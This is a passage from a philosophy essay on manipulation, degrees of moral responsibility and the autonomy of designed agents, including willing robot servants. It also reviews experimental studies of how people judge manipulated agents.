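Blomberg compares this with a story in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of success. Stringer directly controls only his decision and the movement of his finger. Once he has pulled the trigger, a passing bird might stop the bullet. We still blame him for the death, because he intended and foresaw it and his movement caused it in roughly the way he expected. When he talks to Omar, he moves his lips and tongue instead of his finger, but he intends, foresees and causes the same death. Blomberg concludes that Stringer can be fully blameworthy for the killing in both stories, meaning he has no excuse and his blame matches the harm he intended and foresaw.

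Blomberg uses another example to argue that Stringer's actions can be a cause of Omar's decision even if Omar decides freely. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison is still a cause of the death. In the same way, it can be up to Omar whether Stringer's news leads to a killing.

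Anglo-American criminal law treats Stringer more leniently. Under the autonomy doctrine, a free and informed act by a second person breaks "the moral connection" between the first person's act and the harm. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict Stringer for telling Omar the truth. If Stringer had lied and framed Mouzone, an American court could convict him of instigating murder, and a German court could convict both him and Omar as perpetrators. Blomberg accepts that the doctrine may be good policy, since courts can rarely establish what someone like Stringer foresaw, but he rejects it as a moral principle because Stringer might foresee the effect of the truth just as well as the effect of a lie.

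None of this reduces Omar's blame. Blomberg rejects the idea that there is a fixed amount of blame for a wrong, so that the more Stringer deserves, the less Omar does. If he is right, showing how much blame a designer deserves does not show that the designed agent has an excuse.

Blomberg also uses Diana against Deery and Nahmias, who hold that only the most robust cause of an act is responsible for it. In Mele's story she is merely a supremely intelligent being who makes one zygote. Blomberg complains that Deery and Nahmias turned her into a goddess who can also control the circumstances, which makes her link to the act much more robust. Her link is extremely fragile in Mele's version, but Blomberg thinks she is still responsible for what Ernie does because she knows it will happen. That seems right about Diana, but we can't infer anything from her foresight alone about whether Ernie governs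 himself.

### The same probability by different routes

The figure of 0.8 is the chance that Mouzone dies, which depends on whether Omar decides to kill him and whether he succeeds. If Omar is certain to decide to kill him but has only a 0.8 chance of succeeding, the news has fixed his decision. If there is a 0.8 chance that he decides to and he never fails, Mouzone is just as likely to die, but the news has left the decision open. Only the decision bears on Omar's autonomy, so let us suppose that he never fails. Let us also suppose that his decision is not determined, because in a deterministic world 0.8 would measure only how much Stringer doesn't know.

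Now suppose that Stringer tells Omar nothing and instead has a hypnotist plant a desire to kill Mouzone, which Omar can resist but will act on four times in five. Most of us would blame this Omar less than if he had acted on the true report. After the report, he could ask other witnesses, think about whether revenge was worth it, and drop the idea if the story proved false. The planted desire gives him nothing to check. Blomberg's own conditions, which are together sufficient for responsibility, include that the agent's motives did not come from manipulation that bypassed his reasoning. The hypnotised Omar fails this condition, though Blomberg allows that some of his conditions may not be necessary. But Omar can still resist the desire, and he ought to distrust a sudden wish to kill a man who has done him no known harm, so he still seems to deserve some blame.

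A lie falls between the two. Omar reasons about what he has heard, but he starts from a falsehood that Stringer told him, and Blomberg thinks this might reduce Omar's blame. Even the truth can influence someone partly by means other than giving reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics someone may try when reasons have failed, including inducing an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. For example, Stringer might choose to break the news when Omar is drunk, or on the anniversary of the death.

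Finally, suppose someone altered Omar's brain at birth so that he feels every injury as a debt he must repay. He learns about the murder from a newspaper, and the chance that he will kill Mouzone is again 0.8. His situation is like Plum's, except that the act isn't guaranteed. As with Plum, there was no reasoning to bypass, and the alteration has probably affected many of his quarrels and friendships too. It is as hard to excuse this Omar but not the Omar of the original story, who may be just as vengeful by nature, as it is to excuse Plum but not Grey.

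So with the probability held at 0.8, our judgment of Omar still changes with the route the influence takes. De Marco and Cyr describe views about bypassing as the main rival to views about subjection to another agent's will. Both kinds of view concern the route rather than how likely the act was.

Probability can still matter within a route. If Omar would act on the hypnotist's desire ninety-nine times in a hundred, the desire is presumably very hard to resist, and he has a better excuse than if he would act on it once in ten. But if the true report would lead him to kill ninety-nine times in a hundred, he is no less to blame, since he may just be very vengeful. A high probability therefore helps to excuse him only when it indicates a difficulty he can fairly blame on someone else.

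The final probability also doesn't measure how much the influence contributed. If Omar already had a 0.75 chance of killing Mouzone over an unpaid debt, a planted desire that raised the chance to 0.8 would explain little of what he did. Stringer's news, by contrast, may have raised the chance from almost nothing.

### Whether manipulation only reduces blame

If the hypnotised Omar deserves some blame but less than usual, he fits neither the hard line nor the soft line as compatibilists usually draw them. Patrick Todd thinks such judgments are all that an incompatibilist needs. He asks us to imagine that we witness Plum's murder of White and rate his blame at, say, seven out of ten. Then we learn that neuroscientists programmed him at birth. Incompatibilists have tried to persuade everyone to lower the rating to zero, but Todd thinks that even lowering it to six would be enough. His argument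 is roughly as follows:

1. If the programming reduces Plum's blame, then determinism reduces everyone's blame.
2. If determinism reduces everyone's blame, compatibilism is false.
3. The programming does reduce Plum's blame.
4. So compatibilism is false.

For the first premise, Todd relies on Pereboom's comparison of Plum with an ordinary man in a deterministic world. The second premise is more surprising, since someone with reduced responsibility is still responsible. To defend it, Todd asks how determinism could reduce blame without removing it. Factors beyond our control might only reduce blame if they partly shaped our characters, but in a deterministic world they shape them entirely. Having fewer alternatives might also only reduce blame, but on the usual incompatibilist view determinism leaves us none. Since anything that would reduce blame seems to be fully present, Todd thinks it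 should remove blame altogether.

Hannah Tierney thinks compatibilists can admit the reduction. She adds that if responsibility comes in degrees, they can better answer the original argument from manipulation. They could say, for instance, that we feel uneasy about blaming Plum because we notice that he deserves less blame and mistake this for his deserving none. Justin Capes explored a similar position, which he called "mitigating soft compatibilism". But in *Incompatibilism and the Transfer of Non-Responsibility* (2016), he argued that if determinism is true, nobody is even partly responsible for anything. He relied on the principle that a person is not responsible for an outcome if she is responsible neither for any of the circumstances that led to it nor for their leading to it.

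In *Manipulation and mitigation*, Khoury finds that Tierney's reply fails on its own terms, but he thinks compatibilists can offer a parallel argument just as strong as Todd's. One such argument starts with a witness who lowers her blame rating from seven to four but still thinks Plum deserves some blame. If nothing relevant separates him from ordinary people in a deterministic world, they deserve some blame too, and compatibilism is true. Todd has to explain why we should trust her judgment that Plum deserves less blame but not her judgment that he still deserves some. Because the incompatibilist is the one making the objection, the compatibilist only needs to show that the two arguments are equally strong.

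A better reply, I think one can fairly say, would also explain why the rating falls.

Montminy and Tinney (2018), in *Manipulation and Degrees of Blameworthiness*, propose that the manipulated agent is blameworthy, but less so than an unmanipulated one, because it is harder for him to do the right thing. They explain this difficulty in terms of how well he responds to reasons.

This answers Todd's question, because difficulty comes in degrees and determinism does not by itself make anything difficult. A generous woman in a deterministic world may find it easy to be kind. If Plum deserves less blame because his programming made it hard for him to consider White's interests, we can conclude nothing about her from his case, and Todd's first premise is false.

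Like Waller's comparison with the trained shoplifter, the proposal does not distinguish Plum from Grey, who is just as selfish without any programming. We could give both men the same reduction, but being very selfish does not usually excuse acting selfishly. The proposal fits the hypnotised Omar better. He was not already hostile to Mouzone, and the planted desire made it harder for him to do what he would otherwise have done without effort.

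Latham and Tierney (2022), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, give another reason to doubt the first premise. Determinism applies to everything in the universe, while these stories usually involve only one manipulated agent, and they argue that this difference affects how we hold people responsible. Todd's scale illustrates how this might work. Taking three points off Plum's rating makes him less blameworthy than other murderers, but taking three points off everyone's would leave their order unchanged. An incompatibilist can still insist that everyone would then deserve less blame than we had thought.

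### When the world leaves the decision open

Todd's argument concerns agents whose acts are determined, but Omar's decision was open. That might seem to make it easier to hold him responsible, even if someone planted his desire. In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't worried that Ernie will use his free will in a way she doesn't want. He takes her lack of worry as a sign that Ernie isn't free to do otherwise. Stringer, by contrast, has good reason to worry, given a one in five chance of disappointment.

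But one person's nervousness is an unreliable sign that another person is free. Stringer might be nervous only because he doesn't know Omar well enough to be sure what he'll do. And a woman may be quite sure that her husband won't steal from the neighbours, but we don't conclude from this that he is unable to.

Pereboom does not think chance would make us responsible for what we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* explains that most sceptics trace what we do to factors beyond our control, "whether that be determinism, chance, or luck". Pereboom, a sceptic of this kind, argues that if earlier events leave open which decision a person makes, and nothing further about her settles it, she lacks the control required to deserve blame. He allows that she could have this control if she herself, rather than events within her, caused the decision, but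 he doubts that people have this power.

Mele raises a related worry about luck. Suppose two Omars are exactly alike until the moment of decision, when one decides to kill Mouzone and the other decides to go home. Nothing about them before then explains the difference, so the difference looks like luck. Mele regards this as a problem for libertarians, who believe that we have free will and that it requires indeterminism. Blomberg notes that Mele has a second goddess called Diana, a libertarian in an indeterministic universe. She wants to make free agents, so she has to work out where in their decision-making chance would help.

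Kearns's story of an Ernie who might collapse at any moment resembles a case in Mele's reply to Pereboom. Mele gives Plum a tiny chance of becoming incapacitated before the murder. Since Plum seems no more responsible than in Pereboom's version, Mele doubts that determinism was what excused him.

Omar's chance of avoiding the killing is more useful than Plum's, because Omar might decide against it, while Plum could only have collapsed. But the size of the chance probably doesn't matter much. If a planted desire has a four-in-five chance of making one man kill and is certain to make another kill, and both can see equally well why they shouldn't, it would be odd to excuse the second man completely and the first not at all. A designer who leaves some things to chance may therefore threaten autonomy almost as much as one who leaves nothing to chance.

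### Autonomy in degrees

If Omar can be partly excused, he may be partly autonomous. Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, holds that an action is free to the extent that the agent, when acting, was sensitive to the reasons for and against it. On this view, Omar's freedom would depend on how far his decision reflected those reasons. If the planted desire made him ignore the risk of prison and the grief of Mouzone's family, he acted less freely than if he had weighed both and shot Mouzone anyway. The hypnotist's influence would matter only to the extent that it changed Omar's sensitivity to reasons.

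A historical compatibilist would also consider how Omar got the desire, because two men can be equally sensitive to reasons even though a hypnotist planted the desire in only one of them. The hypnotist's contribution could also come in degrees, since Omar might have half-formed the wish for revenge himself before the hypnotist strengthened it.

Treating responsibility as a matter of degree makes the threshold less important for judging single acts. We no longer have to decide whether Omar stops being autonomous when he gives in to a desire nine times in ten instead of eight. We can blame him a little less at nine, if the desire really was harder to resist. This also avoids the sudden jump from full responsibility to none that was a problem for Gudmunsen's account.

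Degrees of autonomy also change what it means to lose autonomy globally. Imagine ten equally important decisions. One man loses all his autonomy over one of them and keeps it over the rest. Another loses a tenth of his autonomy over each. Both keep nine tenths of the possible total, but the first has a complete excuse for one act, while the second has a slight excuse for all ten. Adding up the degrees hides this difference, so we could not work out how to treat both men from the total alone.

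Kaiserman says that freedom comes in degrees but that some actions are free and others are not, so his view still needs a cut-off below which an action is not free at all. In *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility* (2023), Kaiserman quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who admits that his own analysis yields "a scalar distinction" and cannot provide a binary one between responsible and non-responsible conduct. Moore calls this potentially "disquieting", which is understandable because he writes about criminal law, where a court must convict or acquit Omar before it can adjust his sentence.

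A court can draw such a line for practical reasons, such as how well it can judge the evidence or how bad it would be to punish someone unfairly. There need be no exact point at which a hypnotist's influence turns Omar into a different kind of agent. Likewise, there need be no exact point at which an agent counts as designed. We could say how much the designer reduced the agent's autonomy over each act, and calling the agent "designed" would then add nothing to our judgment of those acts.

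## Beth and the willing servant: values the agent cannot give up

Hypnosis gave Omar one murderous desire and left him otherwise unchanged. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes a victim who changes much more. Ann is an extremely hard-working graduate student. Beth, in the same department, works less hard but is thriving in her own way. The dean can't bear Beth's laxness, so he hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin, at least in the respects that matter here. Bales, who retells the story, finds it natural to say that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has severely impaired Beth's autonomy. Since the two women now have much the same psychology, Bales looks for the difference in how they acquired it.

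The dean's purpose presumably explains much of what Beth now does, but Mele's account of what the dean did to her does not depend on how much of her behaviour that purpose explains.

### Causing and compelling

Mele distinguishes causing someone to have a value from compelling her to have it. Other people often cause us to acquire values. A teacher's enthusiasm may cause a girl to love Latin, but she can still ask herself whether Latin is worth the trouble, and lose interest in it. The dean, however, bypassed Beth's capacities for assessing new values, and the values he gave her are unsheddable, because she lacks the psychological resources to weaken them much.

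Ann may be just as unable as Beth to give up her devotion to work. On Mele's account, this doesn't count against Ann's autonomy if she developed her devotion by using the capacities that the dean bypassed in Beth. His historical condition rules out a value because the agent was compelled to have it, not because she holds it firmly.

Suppose the new Beth ruins a rival's experiment so that she can publish first. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her responsibility, and the rival might well agree. Beth knew what she was doing to him and cared more about her paper, so he has the same complaint against her as he would have against Ann. But the Beth of last week would have been appalled, and nothing she thought or did led her to change her mind. One could also hold that both women are responsible, but Beth less so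 because of her history.

### One value or nearly all of them

Now suppose that the dean gives Beth only a strong wish to publish. She still likes long lunches, sings in a choir, and doubts that anyone reads the journals. The wish might keep her in the library for sixty hours a week, so the dean's intervention explains most of what she does. But she can ask why she wants to publish and draw on her other values to answer, and she can let the wish fade if she dislikes her new life. If she thinks it over for a year and decides to keep the wish, it is hard to regard it as merely the dean's, because he caused her to have it but did not compel her to keep it.

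Suppose instead that the dean gives Beth a dislike of footnotes that she can never lose. The dislike explains almost nothing she does, yet on Mele's distinction she is compelled to have it, but not compelled to have the wish to publish. Anyone who measures the dean's influence by how much of Beth's conduct it explains will instead rank the wish to publish as the greater influence.

The ability to revise a value makes no difference until the agent has had time to use it. If Beth cancels a visit to her mother on the first morning because she suddenly wants to write, she has had no chance to examine the desire. If she does the same a year later, she has a much weaker excuse.

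De Marco and Cyr discuss a still milder case of Mele's. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. He feels a few urges every day, all of which he can resist, and occasionally he gives in. A manipulator then flashes subliminal messages that produce about one extra urge a day, and Carl gives in to these extra urges about one time in twenty. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from the manipulator or arose normally.

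The messages bypass Carl's reasoning as thoroughly as the hypnosis bypassed Beth's. Philosophers who say Beth is excused because her reasoning was bypassed therefore add that the change must be significant. "Significant" is no more exact than Gudmunsen's "reasonable", but it describes how much the person changed, not how much of her later behaviour someone else explains.

### Sally, Natalie and the storm

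In a later pair of cases, Mele compares a killer called Chuck with a woman called Sally. When Chuck was young, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholehearted about it. He freely set out to become wholehearted, and succeeded. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased the values that competed with Chuck's and implanted his, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, which surprises her, although she has always found him unpleasant. She reflects on the desire, finds it fits everything she now values, and kills him that afternoon. Many people blame Chuck for killing but excuse Sally.

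De Marco and Cyr compare Sally with Natalie, who was just as sweet. During the night, a strange electromagnetic storm passes over Natalie's house and changes her much as the psychologists changed Sally. She too wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. Many people will excuse her as well. Mele has likewise imagined a brain tumour changing Beth as the dean did, and he presumes that most people who excused her before would still excuse her.

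If Natalie's excuse is as good as Sally's, a sudden reversal of someone's values can excuse her even if no manipulator caused it. Gudmunsen, who thinks such a change excuses someone only if another agent caused it, would have to blame Natalie and excuse Sally, although neither woman could tell from her own experience whether she had been manipulated.

Other variations on Sally's story test whether her excuse depends on what the psychologists wanted. In one, Henry sees her disposing of George's body, so she kills him too, which they neither intended nor foresaw. In another, they bungle the work slightly and she kills Henry instead of George. In a third, they have the wrong address and meant to alter somebody else. They might even have wanted her to bake her neighbour a pie, in which case their purpose would not explain the murder at all, though it explains George's death very well in the original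 story. De Marco and Cyr suspect that anyone who excuses Sally for the original murder will also excuse her for these.

They also challenge Deery and Nahmias's idea that Sally's excuse depends on whether the manipulators are the causal source of her act. Mac is driving a lorry that carries a machine for altering people's values. He drifts onto the rumble strip, and his coffee cup falls on the button. By chance the machine is pointing at Claudia, asleep on a passing bus, and when she gets home she kills her neighbour. If Claudia is a stranger to Mac, almost any small change on the road would have spared her, so her own decision is probably the causal source of the killing. If Mac was instead on his way to alter Claudia in exactly this way, he would have done it later had the cup not fallen, which makes his decision a far more stable cause. Deery and Nahmias may therefore have to blame her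 in the first version and excuse her in the second, although the accident and her thoughts are the same in both.

A view that appeals to bypassing treats all these women alike, but it has trouble with design cases such as Ernie's, in which there was nothing to bypass. De Marco and Cyr accept that every existing view has some counterintuitive result. Still, when an adult's values change overnight, the loss of her old values seems to matter whether or not a manipulator caused it, and a being whose maker gave it its first values has no old ones to lose.

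### Petersen's laundry robot

Petersen defends creating artificial persons designed to want to do our chores. He would condemn the dean, because he thinks it is uncontroversially wrong to give an existing person servile desires against their will. His robots, however, have their desires from the start. One of them might find the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as an orgasm is to humans. This seems arbitrary to us, but our fondness for tea might seem just as arbitrary to the robot. Petersen thinks such a robot is not a slave, because slaves work against their will.

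Petersen puts a dilemma to followers of Kant, who think we must respect any being capable of autonomy. If the robot is capable of autonomy, we respect its ends by letting it do the laundry. If it is not, we can no more wrong it than we can wrong a washing machine. He admits that this is too simple, since autonomy might come in degrees, and a life devoted to laundry might have less of it than a life spent on many ends, such as wisdom and friendship. He answers that building the robot merely adds a contented life to the world, because no philosopher existed beforehand for us to turn into a launderer.

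That may show that the robot has no grievance about being made, but it does not show that the robot governs itself, since a being can have very little autonomy and still be no worse off than if it had never existed.

Petersen also allows that a robot might reason itself out of its love of laundry, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating and priests reason their way out of sex. Forcing such a robot to keep washing clothes would be slavery. But he expects competent designers would make this change at least as hard for the robot as giving up food or sex is for us.

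### Manipulative makers and servants without self-respect

Chomanski thinks it may well be immoral to create servants with humanlike moral status, but he does not think the criminal law should forbid it, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile. His moral objection is that the makers can't help showing an attitude akin to the vice of manipulativeness, like someone who steers other people with highly effective subliminal messages. He concedes that the servants could be fully autonomous on some conceptions of autonomy. If so, a servant who steals could be as much to blame as any other thief, and its makers would still have behaved badly towards it.

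He also considers servants built so that they can choose another life, but choose service in eighty cases out of a hundred. He thinks building them would still be manipulative. He wonders about sixty or fifty-one, and admits that any threshold may be arbitrary. An arbitrary threshold is less of a problem for an objection to the makers than it would be for an account of the servant's autonomy, because makers who want servants may have just as manipulative an attitude if they get them only fifty-one times in a hundred.

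Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza are more concerned with what the servant thinks of itself. In a 2020 chapter, they object mainly to servants who would give up their existence to satisfy some trivial human wish. One of their examples is Sun Probe, an intelligent spacecraft designed to be delighted to destroy itself on a mission to the sun. As *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) explains, they think Sun Probe lacks self-respect if its mission is trivial enough, and that creating it is wrong for that reason. The same paper mentions another objection, that makers of willing servants give them no chance to reflect on and modify their values. This objection would apply even if Sun Probe's mission were to save the human race.

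### Bales's argument

Bales considers a servant to which the easy objections to servitude don't apply. It is roughly as sophisticated as a human being and came into existence wanting to serve. It enjoys its work, never has to do anything wrong, could leave whenever it liked, and has no desires unrelated to its service. Bales argues that creating such a being would still impair its autonomy, by which he means self-government in a broad sense that includes independence of mind. Responsibility requires less than this, so a servant could lack autonomy in his sense and still be to blame for something.

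He objects to what the servant wants and to why its makers gave it those desires. He does not object merely to the desires having external causes, since everyone's desires do. He is also sceptical of Maciej Musiał's argument that intentionally selecting a being's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy.

Everything the servant wants depends on what someone else wants. It vacuums because a human wants a clean room, and it drives because a human wants to be somewhere else. Bales compares it with the wife in a Thomas Hill essay who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Her servility plausibly impairs her autonomy even though she, unlike the servant, has some desires of her own. Bales thinks such a life shows a lack of self-respect however important the tasks are, so his objection covers many more servants than the suicidal ones. But it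 doesn't fully cover Petersen's robot, because a robot that simply loves laundry could happily wash sheets even if no human wanted them washed.

The objection to the makers' reasons does apply to the robot, because its makers gave it a love of laundry for their own convenience. Here Bales assumes that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history and partly on its relations with others. He grants that both assumptions are controversial, but thinks we need them to explain what is wrong in Beth's case and in slavery.

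Bales then needs to distinguish influences that impair autonomy from those that do not, and he first considers Mele's account. Mele says little about beings whose makers implant their desires at creation, but Bales takes him to hold that such beings are compelled if they are practically unable to shed those desires. This version drops the requirement that the influence bypass the agent's capacities, because a being that is only now being created has none to bypass. The willing servant is compelled in this sense because its desire to serve is deep-seated and it has no contrary desires that could prompt it to change.

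Humans are arguably born with unsheddable desires too, such as for food and warmth, but we also have many desires that we can shed or that we developed later through our own capacities. Bales concludes that our desires can be "sufficiently independent" of compulsion, and that on Mele's theory we could make beings that serve us to some extent without impairing their autonomy, if they had a similar variety of other desires. He does not say how many they would need. He notes that the problem on this theory does not depend on servility, since a being whose maker gave it only an unsheddable desire to write symphonies would be no more autonomous.

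Bales prefers a different account, on which an influence impairs someone's autonomy if it shows a lack of respect for their agency. Makers show this disrespect when they direct a being's whole life toward fulfilling their own wishes. Only agents can be disrespectful, so the laws of physics do not threaten anyone's autonomy in this way. But the storm that changed Natalie does not either, so he would need something else to explain her loss.

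He also considers the reply that the servant is not worse off, because it would otherwise not exist. He answers that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off, as when a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table because he thinks she should eat something healthier. This is a good reply to the claim that creating servants must be permissible, but it assumes that servitude impairs autonomy, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

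Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, agrees that deferring to another person undermines autonomy, and also explains this by a relation between people. He thinks someone disposed to defer comes under another person's rule, and that this partly cuts her off from the good of being the author of her own life. On this view, it should not matter whether she was created deferential or became so after twenty years of marriage. The ruler also need not be the maker. A company might build a servant and sell it to a family, and the servant would then defer to people who had no part in designing it.

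### Other values, revision and purpose

It helps to change one feature of a servant at a time. Hob is a robot who wants only to please the Pratt family. Unlike Bales's servant, Hob sometimes does wrong. When Mr Pratt asks for the neighbour's lawnmower, Hob takes it even though he understands that this is theft.

Suppose first that Hob's makers wanted a chess player, but lightning struck the factory and made him servile by accident. This Hob wants exactly what the Hob designed to serve wants, and he steals the mower for the same reasons. The makers may have wronged only the Hob they designed to serve, but it is hard to see why only that Hob should have an excuse for the theft.

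We could instead give Hob the ability to drop any desire it finds good reason to drop. *Artificial Persons* (2026) maintains that an AI exercises rational autonomy when it has ends it can articulate, defend and revise on reasonable grounds. But if Hob judges every reason by what the Pratts want, it will never find grounds for wanting anything else unless the Pratts tell it to. The ability to revise a value is of little use to an agent with no other values to judge it by. Beth could reconsider her wish to publish because she still cared about her choir and her long lunches.

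Finally, suppose the makers also give Hob a friendship with the neighbour and a dislike of cheating people, and make it unable to give up any of its desires. Hob now has reasons to refuse Mr Pratt's request, even though it cannot stop wanting to please him. An agent can resist a desire it cannot give up, just as a father who cannot stop loving his son can still refuse to lie to the police for him. If this Hob takes the mower anyway, it has a worse excuse than the Hob who wanted only to please the Pratts, although its makers chose all its values and their choices explain at least as much of what it does.

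On Mele's theory, as Bales reads it, this Hob is still compelled because it can't shed any of its desires. That seems too strict if the question is whether Hob is to blame for the theft. To refuse to steal the lawnmower, Hob needed a value that could compete with its desire to please the Pratts. Just having more values, such as a love of brass bands, would not have helped. Even the original Hob may have had what it needed to refuse, if understanding that an act is wrong can move an agent who has no prior desire to avoid wrongdoing. Philosophers disagree about whether it can.

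A historical compatibilist might add that Hob needs a past. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, considers imaginary agents who come into existence fully formed and have not yet done anything. He uses them to ask whether the historical condition should be positive, requiring a certain kind of past, or negative, only ruling out the wrong kind. If it is positive, Hob is not responsible for anything it does on its first morning, whatever it values. If it is negative, Hob could be responsible at once.

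Ann and Beth are now alike in their other values and their ability to revise them, so anyone who blames Ann and excuses Beth must be relying on what the dean took from Beth. Hob never had anything for its makers to take. If the original Hob has an excuse, it is that it had nothing else to care about. A human born with a single obsession and no other concerns could offer the same excuse, even though nobody designed them.

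## What survey participants say about manipulated agents

Arguments about Plum, Ernie and Beth usually start from a verdict that the philosopher expects readers to share. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have tested whether other people share it, and which details of the stories affect their verdicts. They typically recruit a few hundred people online, give each one a short story, and ask how much they agree with statements such as "Bill is morally responsible for killing Mrs. White".

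### The tourist and the businessman

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of the six stories, Cedric is having breakfast when a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he knocks the table into Cedric, who falls and dies. The tourist planned all of this. In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman knocks the table into Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

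Participants rated the businessman's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. Across the six stories, characters like the businessman scored 2.21 points lower when someone had manipulated them than when an animal or object had triggered their behaviour.

A scheming tourist differs from a pigeon in many ways, so the other six experiments added the differences one at a time.

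| What the experiment adds to the first cause | Change in the second person's rating |
|---|---|
| It is a human, not an animal or object, but still acts by accident | Not significant |
| The human acts on purpose but foresees nothing | Not significant |
| The human foresees what the second person will do | Not significant |
| The human intends what the second person will do | Down 0.40 |
| The human also intends the death | Down 0.57 |
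| The human brings it about by bypassing the second person's normal reasoning | Down 1.79 |

The last two figures are for stories in which the second person also intends the death. Before the final change, the tourist drops a nut, knowing that the businessman will kill to avoid the hot coffee. After the change, the tourist uses the drug.

Only manipulation that bypassed the victim's reasoning brought the average rating below the midpoint of the scale, to 3.63. Murray and Lombrozo think this counts against manipulation arguments, because people excuse the victim only in that case, and determinism as such doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning.

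The small drops in responsibility ratings when another person intended the outcome may have little to do with manipulation. Participants also held the tourist less responsible when the businessman intended Cedric's death, although the businessman could not have influenced the tourist's earlier act. Bypassing, by contrast, affected ratings of the manipulated person much more than anything about that person affected ratings of the manipulator.

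To explain the results, Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people respond to how robustly an outcome depends on each agent. If one agent intends the outcome, the outcome depends more on her and less on everyone else. This resembles Deery and Nahmias's idea of a causal source, but Murray and Lombrozo use it to explain how people assign responsibility, not to decide who is responsible.

The largest result is hard to interpret because the two businessmen differ in several ways. The one who fears the coffee already preferred killing to being scalded, while the drugged one acquired a desperate wish to kill only a moment ago. Participants might be excusing the drugged businessman because his desire is new or hard to resist, rather than because it bypassed his reasoning.

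The experiments also never include accidental bypassing, so they don't show whether people would, like Gudmunsen, treat a nurse who gives a newborn the wrong drug differently from a mutation with the same effect. Murray and Lombrozo report a related result from Adam Feltz, who found in 2013 that people attributed significantly more responsibility to an agent affected by a brain tumour than to one affected by an intentional manipulator. Feltz also tested Pereboom's four cases. The average rating fell below the midpoint only when someone directly and intentionally manipulated the agent, so on average his participants did not excuse the man whose manipulators had programmed him genetically.

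### The government and the hungry workers

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), looked more closely at manipulators' intentions, using a story in which nobody interferes with anyone's brain. A government causes a severe food shortage, and hungry industrial workers raid a village and kill innocent people. In one version the government causes the shortage by accident. In the other it does so to provoke the raid, and the workers don't know about the plan. Among 78 participants, the workers' average blame was 5.32 out of 7 in the first version and 4.35 in the second. The difference, 0.62 standard deviations, is one researchers usually call medium-sized.

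In a second study, with 334 people, the government always wanted the workers to attack one particular village. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking that village (3.89) than for attacking a different one (4.27), a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Whether the act matches the plan therefore seems to matter a little, although the two versions also differ in whether the government knew what would happen.

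Phillips and Shaw used three further stories to test whether the workers get less blame because the government takes a larger share, and found no support for this. Participants' views of how far the manipulator had made the others act accounted for the reduction in blame, but their views of how badly the manipulator had behaved did not. This fits Blomberg's view that two people do not divide a fixed amount of blame between them.

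In the last study, participants did not think the shortage was a stronger cause of the raid when the government had planned it. They apparently saw the government as controlling the workers from a distance, without putting the workers under any more pressure. As a description of how people think, this supports Waller's claim that a manipulator's effective intentions reduce blame. But Fischer could still ask why those intentions should reduce blame, since the workers are just as hungry in both versions and have the same reasons not to kill anyone.

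### Dr Z and the real Bill

In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Sripada (2012) used a manipulator who starts much earlier. Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, hates Mrs White. He takes the infant Bill from an orphanage and scripts the major events of his childhood so that Bill will grow up wanting to kill her. Bill thinks the matter over calmly, kills her, and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. In the comparison version, a family adopts Bill before Dr Z can begin, and Bill comes to hate Mrs White by chance.

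Of 240 participants, those who read about the manipulated Bill thought he was less free and responsible than the others did. They were also more likely to think that the killing did not reflect who he was "deep down inside", and that he had acted on false or missing information. These two beliefs statistically accounted for 82% of the difference in how free and responsible participants thought he was. Sripada concluded that people excuse Bill because they think he acted out of ignorance or against his "deep self", roughly his most deeply held values. Compatibilists can accept both excuses without having to excuse everyone.

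In *Outsourcing the deep self* (2016), Björnsson objects that some of Sripada's statements mixed up Bill's values with Dr Z's part in the killing. One of them said that the real Bill did not truly want to kill Mrs White, and that he killed her "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". Someone might agree with this because of what Dr Z did, without thinking about Bill's values at all.

Björnsson therefore repeated the study without these references to Dr Z, and analysed the answers of 301 people. On a seven-point scale of free will, responsibility and deserved punishment, the manipulated Bill scored 5.1 and the other Bill 6.6. This time, beliefs about Bill's deep self and information left 43% of the reduction unexplained. Björnsson also asked how much participants agreed that the killing was "ultimately explained by factors outside his control". Average agreement was 4.9 for the manipulated Bill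 and 2.1 for the other.

He then compared statistical models of which judgments influence which. The models fitted better if doubts about Bill's deep self did not influence judgments of his responsibility. People may first decide that Dr Z was behind what Bill did, and for that reason say that the real Bill didn't want to kill anyone.

That is plausible, but Björnsson had to infer the order of influence from answers each person gave in a single sitting. Sripada tried changing one belief to see whether the others followed. When he added a paragraph stressing that Bill knew right from wrong and acted on his own core values, people saw Bill as freer, but according to Björnsson, their ratings stayed closer to those for the original manipulated Bill than to those for the Bill whom Dr Z never reached.

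### Whose motives explain the killing

Björnsson's more general hypothesis is that people hold someone responsible for an act if they see that person's own motives as a significant part of its explanation. If we know only that Bill hated Mrs White, we explain the murder by his hatred. Once we hear about Dr Z, we may explain it by Dr Z's plan instead and see the hatred as one of the steps by which the plan worked, even if the hatred is just as strong.

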